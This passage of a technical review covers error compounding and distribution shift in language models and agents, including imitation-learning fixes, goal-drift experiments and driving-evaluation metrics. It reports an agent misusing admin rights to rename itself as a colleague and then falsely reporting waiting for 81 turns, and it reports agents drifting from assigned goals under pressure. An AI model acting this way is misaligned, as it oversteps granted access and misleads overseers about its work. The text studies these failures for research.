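Arbuzov and colleagues report that models routinely correct their earlier claims partway through an answer. They also point to methods that add external checks. One is tree search, in which the model explores several possible next steps and can abandon the bad ones. This raised GPT-4's success rate on a number puzzle from 4% to 74%. Another method samples many solutions to the same problem and takes the most common answer, which raised accuracy on a set of school math problems by 17.9 percentage points.

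The gain from voting is weaker evidence against LeCun's formula than Arbuzov and colleagues suggest. If each solution is right 37% of the time and the wrong ones all reach different answers, the right answer easily wins the vote even when every solution obeys the formula. The gain shows that solutions fail in different ways, but not that a model corrects its own errors within one long answer.

Detecting an error also doesn't guarantee a correction. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), models often got the last digit of an answer wrong when they wrote the whole answer, but predicted it more accurately when given the correct earlier digits. The paper cites work in which a model's internal activity revealed that the preceding text was wrong, and suggests that the model may then continue with wrong output because that fits the text so far. If so, this is partly a result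 of training the model to continue text as its author would, which includes continuing a bad calculation with more errors.

The repair rate therefore depends on what a model has learned to do after its own mistakes, and it cannot be determined from a per-token error rate or from text written by people. The methods below try to raise it by training the model on those mistakes.

### On-policy distillation

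*Distillation* trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the output of a larger one, the teacher. It usually uses a fixed set of texts, so it has the same flaw as behavior cloning. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, instead train the student on text it generates itself. The teacher computes next-token probabilities at every position in that text, including the positions after the student's mistakes, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

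If $\pi$ is the student, $\pi^*$ the teacher, $x$ a prompt and $s_n$ the prompt plus the first $n-1$ tokens of the student's answer $y$, which has $L$ tokens, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} D\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_n)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_n)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Agarwal and colleagues took the idea from DAgger, with the teacher in the role of the expert. They also follow DAgger in treating the sampled text as fixed during each update, so the training algorithm doesn't calculate how a change in the student would change its future states.

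On-policy distillation differs from DAgger in two ways. The teacher gives a probability for every possible token, which contains more information than the single action DAgger's expert names for each state. On-policy distillation also samples new text at each training step, whereas DAgger keeps all its old data. The student must therefore already write reasonably well at the start, and Agarwal and colleagues began with students that had gone through ordinary supervised training.

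$D$ determines which errors are penalized most. The *forward KL divergence*, the usual choice, averages the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. The *reverse KL divergence* averages the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's, weighted by the student's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 99.9% and 0.1%, and the student gives them 90% and 10%. The forward divergence is 0.10 and the reverse is 0.37, because the reverse gives more weight to the second token, which the student writes far more often than the teacher would. Reverse KL is a natural measure of how much a student differs from the teacher on the student's own text, though it can make the student's output less varied.

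Agarwal and colleagues tested students with 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher with about 3 billion. On-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as the standard distillation methods did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems. These models are tiny by current standards, and the tasks needed only a single answer, so an environment's responses could not shift the states.

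### Corrections from a stronger agent

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, looked for the shift in agents that fix software bugs in runs of up to 80 turns. The student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had trained on recorded runs of a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran the students and the expert 50 times each on ten problems and used another model to convert each transcript, turn by turn, into a list of numbers that represents its content. They then compared the students' distributions with the expert's.

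The distance between student and expert dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close together throughout, so behavior cloning had not kept the students near the expert's states. Ten problems is a small sample, though, and a transcript can differ because the student found another good way to fix the problem. The measure also doesn't show whether an agent has strayed from its assigned goal, an effect called *goal drift*.

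To create training data for these states, Lauffer and colleagues have the student start a task, then switch to the expert after a random number of turns, up to 30. The expert receives the student's transcript as if it were its own and finishes the task. In one example, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. The training set includes only runs whose final code passes the tests, and the student learns only from the expert's part.

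With the 32-billion-parameter student, 62% of the mixed runs on the main set of training problems ended in a working fix, while the student's own runs on training problems succeeded 36% of the time. Many of the student's early turns evidently left the task solvable, at least for a stronger model. In the DAgger bound's terms, these tasks are fairly recoverable. The no-repair assumption fails here, although it may still describe a weak agent on its own well.

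Lauffer and colleagues then trained the student on different mixtures of data and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from software projects.

| Training data added to the 32-billion-parameter student | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
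| Corrected and expert runs, but also learning from the student's own turns | 31.8% |
| Corrected and expert runs, but without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Training on about 1,900 mixed runs led the student to solve 15 more of 500 bugs than training on 3,000 expert runs. Training on the student's turns as well removed nearly all the benefit, because it taught the student to repeat the behavior that had needed correction. Some students read the same files over and over but eventually solved an easy problem, so a filter that keeps successful runs also keeps runs with loops. Without a separate filter for loops, training made the 7-billion-parameter student worse.

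Unlike DAgger, this method lets the expert finish the task, so a test can check whether its corrections worked. But after the expert takes over, its actions rather than the student's determine which states are reached, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply. Lauffer and colleagues collected the corrections from a fixed student. As training changes the student, it may reach other states, which further rounds of corrections could cover.

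### Mixing teacher and student turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original algorithm in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. At each turn of a software task, a random draw decides whether the teacher or the student acts, and the teacher's share of the turns shrinks from one training round to the next. As in DAgger, the student trains to reproduce the action the teacher would have taken in every state, and here an action is a whole turn. This requires only the teacher's text, whereas on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities in a form that the providers of closed models such as GPT and Gemini don't make available.

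Early help from the teacher is meant to solve a *cold-start* problem, in which a weak student acting alone soon gets stuck and the teacher then labels runs that make no progress. Ross and colleagues had given the same explanation for the slightly better results when the planner sometimes freed Mario.

The students were versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a related model with 30 billion. The students trained on 2,338 software tasks and were tested on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, because the other 34 didn't run in the researchers' setup. The comparison included three other training methods: supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs, on-policy distillation on the student's own runs with token-level scores from the teacher, and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at a task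 and rewards each one relative to the others. A further variant let the student act first and the teacher finish the run. Li and colleagues named it after AggreVaTe, but it borrows only the handover and uses the teacher's actions as labels, whereas AggreVaTe uses measured costs.

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
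| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing did best at both student sizes. It also did best on 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, where the smaller student solved 17 with it, 16 with distillation and 15 with supervised fine-tuning. Some evidence also supports the cold-start explanation. After 3,000 training samples, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 20% of a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified with turn-by-turn mixing and 13% with on-policy distillation.

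The lead is small compared with the noise. For the smaller student, 27.3% is about 127 of 466 tasks and 23.4% is about 109. If the two results were independent samples, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The ranking is the same at both student sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But mixing and distillation also use different labels and loss functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing control.

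The best of these students solved only 30% of the tasks. Li and colleagues list three published systems of about 32 billion parameters, which solved 20.6%, 34.4% and 36.6%. GRPO barely improved on the untrained model, but they trained with it on only 293 tasks, so its result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. A larger student may make fewer of the early errors that this method corrects, and the experiments don't show whether the method would keep its advantage.

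Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices were from the teacher's on the student's own states. They ran each student on 100 tasks and calculated the reverse KL divergence at every token. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 as the amount of training data grew, then rose to about 0.126. With turn-by-turn mixing, it stayed near 0.10 and ended about 20% lower than with supervised fine-tuning.

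They attribute the rise in divergence to covariate shift, which is plausible because adding more of the teacher's runs can't cover states that only the student reaches. But they measured divergence only on the student's states, where it would also rise if the student had become worse at copying the teacher everywhere, for example by overfitting. Splitting the error into loss and shift, as Laskey and colleagues did, would require measuring divergence on the teacher's states too.

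### Small changes that add up over a long answer

Reinforcement learning can still involve distribution shift, even though it trains a model on its own answers. Sampling long answers is slow, so training programs reuse each batch for several updates. Cai and colleagues sample 1,024 answers at a time and update the model eight times before sampling again. After the first update, the answers come from an older policy, $\mu$, than the policy in training, $\pi$.

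Programs usually correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio $\pi(o_t\mid s_t)/\mu(o_t\mid s_t)$, where $o_t$ is the token and $s_t$ the text before it. GRPO does so. Cai and colleagues prove that the exact correction contains a second factor, for how much more or less often the new policy would reach that text at all. Because only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, this factor is the product of all the earlier token ratios:

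$$\frac{d^t_\pi(s_t)}{d^t_\mu(s_t)} = \prod_{i=1}^{t-1}\frac{\pi(o_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(o_i\mid s_i)}$$

In measurements made during GRPO training, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's for single tokens stayed fairly stable from the beginning of an answer to the end. The same ratio for states, meaning the probability of reaching the text so far, moved steadily further from 1. Small differences per token can cause this because the ratio for a state is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each token's ratio typically differs from 1 by 1% in a random direction, then after 10,000 tokens the logarithm of the product typically differs from zero by $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 = 1$. The new policy would then typically be more or less likely than the old one to reach that text by a factor of about 2.7, and a check on single tokens would not detect the difference.

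This drift occurs between two versions of a model during training rather than between training and deployment, but it arises in the same way as the van's. In both cases, the policy's influence on later states multiplies over the steps, and comparing single actions does not measure it.

Multiplying by the exact correction made training unstable, because the product varies too much over long answers. Cai and colleagues' method, TAPO (Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization), replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token ratios so far. The update stops pushing this mean further from 1 once it passes a limit, which is 20% at the first token and shrinks to a few hundredths of a percent at the end of the longest answers.

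The geometric mean turns a product of 2.7 after 10,000 tokens into about 1.0001, so TAPO barely reweights the states that have drifted. In practice it works more like a brake that tightens as the answer gets longer. With an 8-billion-parameter model, TAPO raised the average score on four sets of competition math problems from GRPO's 27.7% to 41.0%, and on four sets of programming problems from 52.4% to 58.6%. But RIPO, another recent method that corrects only single tokens, reached 40.5% and 57.2%. The drift is therefore better established than the benefit of TAPO's correction.

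## Drift in long runs of language-model agents

An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent used its administrator rights in the chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe this run in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They write that no single step was a familiar kind of model error and that the damage came from how the steps connected.

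By the end of the run, the agent's *context*, the text it reads before each action, had grown long. It included a record of the agent's own mistakes, followed by dozens of near-identical reports that it was still waiting. The environment had changed too, since the company chat now had a user named Alex Turner who was really the agent. Other tasks add pressure, such as repeated messages urging the agent toward a different goal. Any of these can change what an agent does next, and they tend to grow together as a run gets longer. The log of a failed run is therefore not enough to tell which of them was responsible. That takes an experiment that changes one and holds the others fixed.

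A long task doesn't always mean a long context, because the *harness*, the software that runs the model and its tools, can summarize or discard old steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,547 papers for *The Horizon Gap*, point out that the number of steps is a property of the task, while the amount of text a model can read at once is a property of the model. Researchers can also use the harness to give the model a different history.

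### A running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which only the length is difficult. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with an integer between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user names one word, and the model must add its number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

A step counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the total should be 45 but the model has written 40, and the next word is worth 12, a step that gives 52 is correct. In Kääriäinen's copied sequence, one failure made the following outputs wrong as well. Here the scoring ignores inherited errors, so falling accuracy per step means the model is making new mistakes more often.

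Except for two models with 4 billion parameters, every model got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs got longer.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, in the same format, and varied the share that were wrong. They then measured accuracy at a fixed later turn, such as turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any loss of accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from the length of the context. Changing the share of wrong answers at a fixed turn isolates the effect of the mistakes, because the length stays the same.

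Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even after a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

Their explanation is that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of wrong answers in its record. The same ability lets a model learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. He et al. had found almost no exposure bias in ordinary text, but their scores measured mostly style, whereas every step of this task has a right answer.

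The Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another is that the harness removed their earlier reasoning, and the reasoning they wrote for the new turn didn't refer to their earlier answers. A model can ignore its earlier answers in this task because the words it has to add are all still in the context. An agent that has already edited twenty files can't start from the original ones so easily, so this result may not hold for other work.

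Deleting the older turns also helped a lot, but this method works here only because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. Telling models to check their earlier totals helped less. The Gemma models improved at first but filled their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic errors while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in less artificial tasks. They read another group's notes on failed agent runs and counted those in which the agent seemed to repeat or build on its own mistakes. The share was about 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks described in text. These estimates are rough because an agent may repeat a failed action when it cannot find a better one, even if having the failure in its context has no effect. Nobody reran the tasks with the mistakes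 removed, the decisive step in the arithmetic experiment.

### Pressure to change goals

Goal drift is harder to measure than an arithmetic error, because someone has to decide which actions serve which goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) uses a stock-trading simulation in which each available stock serves one of two goals. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm. Its *system prompt*, the instructions at the start of the context, tells it either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in.

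In one version, the agent trades for 30 simulated quarters while emails and news articles, such as a pension fund's complaint about low returns, push it toward the other goal. No message contains a direct instruction to change goals. The drift score compares the agent's purchases with those of an agent under no pressure. If the agent under no pressure puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks and the pressured agent puts in 60%, the score is 0.2.

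All four models drifted when the system prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding sentences saying that the agent had no other goal nearly eliminated the drift.

The stronger prompt didn't prevent drift in another version, where the agent first had to pursue profit for a set number of quarters as a means to its real goal, and then switch to cutting emissions. Drift grew with the length of the first phase in all four models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens), and its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell the old stocks. The other models also did worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

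An agent under pressure can stay on course by repeating its early behavior, but an agent that has to switch goals must do the opposite of what its transcript shows. The agent's earlier purchases were not mistakes, because it had been instructed to make them. So a long record of any behavior, not only mistakes, can influence an agent when that behavior no longer fits the situation.

Arike and colleagues tried to separate this influence from the effect of length. They replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than in the original experiment, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell. Length alone therefore explains little of the drift. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool results with random text. Drift increased with the number of these replies.

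That suggests agents copy what they seem to have done before, but it is weaker evidence that their goals change, because an agent that copies random text buys nothing and the score counts an unspent budget as drift. Most correlations between this test and the original one were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

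In a final test, Arike and colleagues had models continue each other's transcripts. GPT-4o mini drifted less when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the first phase. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued a first phase written by GPT-4o mini, it made some purchases for the wrong goal, which it had never done in its own runs. Most of the individual differences weren't statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) makes the swap its main experiment, using newer models in the same trading simulation. The drift score depends on the agent's current holdings, so it can return to zero after an agent drifts. If an agent has invested its whole budget, the score is the share of its holdings in the wrong stocks.

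Menon and colleagues had each model run on its own for 30 quarters under pressure, with profit as its goal. Every newer model showed no drift or almost none. Only GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, drifted. They then put one 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted into each newer model's context and had that model continue for 10 more quarters under the same kind of pressure.

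Several of the models now drifted too. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly moved the portfolio further in the wrong direction. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

In a single agent's run, the same policy writes the transcript and responds to it, so a weak agent may drift because it writes worse transcripts or because it handles any given transcript worse. The handover isolates the effect of the state by keeping the model and its instructions the same and changing only the starting state, so any difference in behavior must come from that state. Lan and colleagues' handovers between walking robots used the same design, with a similar result.

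A model's good record in its own runs therefore doesn't show how it would behave after a bad start. But the experiment doesn't show how often a model would get into a bad state unaided, and the newer models didn't do so in 30 quarters. Bad starts are a more immediate concern where several models share a task, or where a stronger model takes over a weaker one's unfinished work.

The state in this experiment also has two parts, GPT-4o mini's transcript and its portfolio, and the new model receives both. This matters most in the version with a change of goals, where the new model took control 10 quarters after the agent should have switched to pursuing profit. When the first phase had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues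 count this as drift because the system prompt told the models to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, but it could also be reluctance to undo someone else's investments. Handing over the transcript with a corrected portfolio, or the portfolio with a clean transcript, would separate the two influences.

The researchers also tested how a model responds to its own transcript. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched when reasoning was on.

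Models that put the system prompt above a user's messages weren't consistently better at resisting drift. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B obeyed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the most likely to take on drift from a transcript. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, although they had switched goals without trouble.

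Agents drifted less in a simulated emergency room, where they had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but received messages urging them to rank by medical need. When models took over from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B drifted noticeably under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash did after a change of goals. Menon and colleagues suggest that drift was weaker because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they also mention run length and the models' own preferences about whom to treat first as possible explanations. The experiment had five runs per condition, compared with ten in the trading simulation, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

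Such findings also become outdated quickly. Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it. Less than a year later, pressure alone no longer made the newer models drift. The vulnerability to another agent's transcript may also fade, or it may persist in harder tasks. Both studies gave the agent a choice between two goals, with a fairly clear right answer, and tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

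### Actions that change the environment

An agent's actions can also change the environment it later faces, even if nothing in its transcript looks wrong. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, recount an incident in which email agents kept storing large attachments until the mail server stopped working, though storing each file was valid by itself. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes the general case, in which a sequence of acceptable actions gradually shifts the environment into an unsafe state, where a normally safe action is no longer safe.

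This could have happened even if the email agents had kept storing files exactly as before. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, hypothesizes that an agent's actions can also change its later behavior, by moving a system into a risky state in which the agent is more likely to choose risky actions. The paper defines these effects using a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state.

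The hypothesis has the same structure as the road with two positions. Suppose an agent takes a risky action 1% of the time in a normal state and 10% of the time in a risky state, and its first risky action makes the state risky for the rest of the run. Over 100 turns, it will take an average of 4.3 risky actions. Testing only single actions from a normal state would give an estimate of 1 risky action over 100 turns.

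The paper reports that the effect occurs in practice, in a simulated experiment modeled on traffic monitoring, but this one setting can't establish how large the effect is for agents doing other work. To attribute the effect to the environment alone, an experiment would also need to start the agent in the risky state with an empty transcript. Otherwise the record of its earlier risky actions could be causing the later ones, as in the arithmetic and trading experiments.

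### Failures that need a long run

Some failures can't occur in a short task. In Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench (2025), a model runs a simulated vending business. Each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, every model in that study had some runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. A model can't forget an earlier order in a test with only one decision.

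Wang, Bai and colleagues studied the effect of length more systematically with a benchmark called HORIZON. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions that could complete it, so a purchase that could be made in 8 actions is a short task even if an agent takes 50. They then lengthened tasks step by step, either by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. Each harder set includes the easier one, which keeps the comparison fair. They collected over 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, in operating systems, in databases and with simulated robots.

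Success rates fell slowly, then sharply. The sharp drop came very early on websites and later in operating systems and databases, while robots did badly after even small extensions of the task. After the drop in the first three settings, the stronger and weaker models were hard to tell apart.

Wang, Bai and colleagues sort the failures into seven types. Four also occur in short tasks: misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instructions, making false assumptions and planning badly. They consider the other three mainly a problem of long runs:

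- In *catastrophic forgetting*, an instruction is still in the context but no longer affects the agent's actions. One agent filtered a shop for new products and, after a long series of pages, added a refurbished one to the cart.
- In *history error accumulation*, later steps build on an early mistake. One agent left deleted records in an intermediate table, and every later result came out too high.
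- In *memory limitation*, the information is gone because the harness has cut or summarized the transcript to fit the context.

These types correspond fairly well to the separate causes. The first resembles the effect of length. The second resembles self-conditioning, except that in the second type an early mistake can spoil later work even if the agent makes no new ones. The third comes from the harness.

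The paper claims that planning and memory problems make up a larger share of failures as tasks get longer. But its main text breaks failures down by type of environment, not by task length, so the breakdown doesn't directly support the claim. A language model assigned most of the failure labels. On 40 failed runs, its agreement with a human expert was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts reached only 0.61 with each other, so classifying failures is partly a matter of judgment.

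Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using a language model to trace each failure back to the earliest error that led to it. In the larger of their two collections, this error typically came 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the transcript contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the run failed, but the agents made use of it in only 7.

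An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop came back in a different form. The researchers judged that returning the agents to the point just before the error would have fixed it in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agents would have repeated it.

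This fits the finding that mistakes in the context lead to more mistakes, but it can't confirm it, because the sample contains only failed runs and agents may ignore contrary evidence just as often in runs that succeed. No human has yet checked the labels for consistency. Using a simple text search that needed no judgment, the researchers found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 45% of one system's long runs. In all but one of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Such a run looks as if the agent drifted off task, although the software around it caused the ending. All the runs took place in sandboxes and none affected an outside system, so they can't show how often agents make their own later work riskier by changing their environment.

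## Offline scores and behavior in closed loop

Testing an agent by running it is slow, and with a car it can be dangerous. Developers therefore often use an *open-loop* test, which scores the agent's actions on recorded states. In a *closed-loop* test, the agent's actions determine the next state. Driving offers the best evidence on how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop results, because researchers have tested many of the same networks both ways.

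### Steering error and completed trips

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, a simulator of towns with traffic and weather. A program with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian supplied the correct steering. The open-loop score was the mean squared difference between the network's steering and the program's on recorded images. The closed-loop score was the share of 25 trips the network completed in a town and weather absent from its training data.

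The table shows how strongly the two scores correlated, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect straight line).

| Recordings used for the open-loop score | Correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|
| One forward camera, normal driving | 0.39 |
| One forward camera, noise added to the steering | 0.54 |
| Three cameras, two of them angled to the sides | 0.77 |

Steering error on ordinary recordings accounted for only about 15% of the variation in driving success (the square of the first figure). The noise and the side cameras add views of a badly placed car, as they did when used for training. Each network's driving results were the same in every row, so much of the weak correlation came from testing only on states the expert usually visits.

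The correlations cover only the half of the networks with the better open-loop scores. This restriction probably lowers the correlations, but developers also have to choose among good candidates.

The choice of error measure also affected the correlation. Counting how often the steering was off by more than 10% of the correct angle raised it from 0.39 to 0.64, even with one camera and normal driving. In 12 comparisons where the researchers varied one training choice, the model that drove best had the lowest count in 10 and the lowest squared error in 6.

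Average error can also hide the mistakes that cause crashes. Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one completed most trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large but brief error barely changes an average over hours of driving.

### Planners that trade places

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that open-loop and closed-loop scores could even move in opposite directions. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, which gives planners the exact positions of everything around the car. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planned path matches the human's over the next eight seconds. Its closed-loop score increases with progress and comfort and decreases with collisions and leaving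 the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100. In the closed-loop column below, the other cars react to the planner.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, a simple rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| Urban Driver, a learned planner | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, a learned planner that isn't told the car's own motion | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Open, a small network that sees only the route and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
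| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which is PDM-Closed with a learned adjustment | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, although it received no information about other cars. In one example, its small errors fed into its next predictions after half a second of simulation, and it eventually drove off the road.

Distribution shift doesn't explain the whole gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores. PDM-Hybrid's network changes only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, and the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds. The car therefore drives as it did under PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. Dauner and colleagues also show IDM choosing a different lane from the human driver, which lowers its open-loop score even though it drives safely. *Planning-Oriented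 End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this penalty on valid alternatives as a separate cause of disagreement between the scores, alongside the shift in states, the missing reactions of other drivers and details of the controller.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer networks haven't made the simple scores more reliable. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 models in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometers. They compared open-loop errors with the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. The two measures that had done best with one camera in 2018 had correlations of 0.56 and 0.22 with the driving score.

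Their own measure gives an error more weight when the network is unsure. The weight is the variance of the network's answers over several runs on the same image with random parts switched off. This raised the correlation to 0.69, and estimating the uncertainty from an ensemble of networks raised it to 0.80. But on a remote-controlled car driving across a pedestrian plaza, the unweighted error correlated better with the driving score. Many of the 82 models were also copies of one another with 10% to 30% of their units switched off, and these may not differ in the ways that competing designs do.

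NAVSIM, a more recent benchmark, simulates the planned path for four seconds while other cars repeat their recorded movements, then checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, instead of comparing the path with the human's. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA, and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of scores.

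They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between ordinary distance error and driving score for seven planners, where a perfect predictor would reach −1, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. Neither value is distinguishable from zero with so few planners. The 0.90 is also uncertain, since a 95% interval for eight planners runs from roughly 0.5 to nearly 1.

NAVSIM still ranked some planners wrongly. SafeDrive, which had the best collision score, came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but their data make that doubtful. Two planners that ranked below SafeDrive on NAVSIM and above it on Bench2Drive had made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM, and the version of the driving score they used records slow driving separately. The eight planners' driving scores ranged from 46 to 89, so NAVSIM may be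 good at telling weak planners from strong ones but unreliable for choosing between two strong ones.

Aich and colleagues found that NAVSIM's score predicted driving performance in their CARLA tests less well than their uncertainty-weighted error. How well an open-loop score works depends on which models are being ranked. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which open-loop loss predicted closed-loop failures as one type of network grew larger and was trained on more data, but not across different types of network.

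Some differences between planners can't appear in open loop. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of driving through highway work zones, ran two planners in closed loop and got nearly equal overall scores. One drove more aggressively and completed more of its routes, while the other committed fewer infractions. On a recording, both planners advance at the recorded car's pace, so an open-loop test can't reveal this trade-off. The closed-loop test was possible only in the simulator, because the benchmark's recordings of real highways don't respond to a planner.

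### Simulating a few seconds from a recording

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) adds some of the missing states without running a full simulation. Before any planner is tested, the method reconstructs each recorded scene in 3D and renders what the cameras would show from other positions four seconds later. These positions are spaced every half meter up to two meters to either side of the human driver's path, and every five meters along it.

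In the first stage of the test, the planner plans four seconds from the real images and a simple simulation finds where its car ends up. In the second stage, it plans again from each rendered view. The views nearest to the place where its car ended up count most, with weights

$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-\hat x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = 0.1$$

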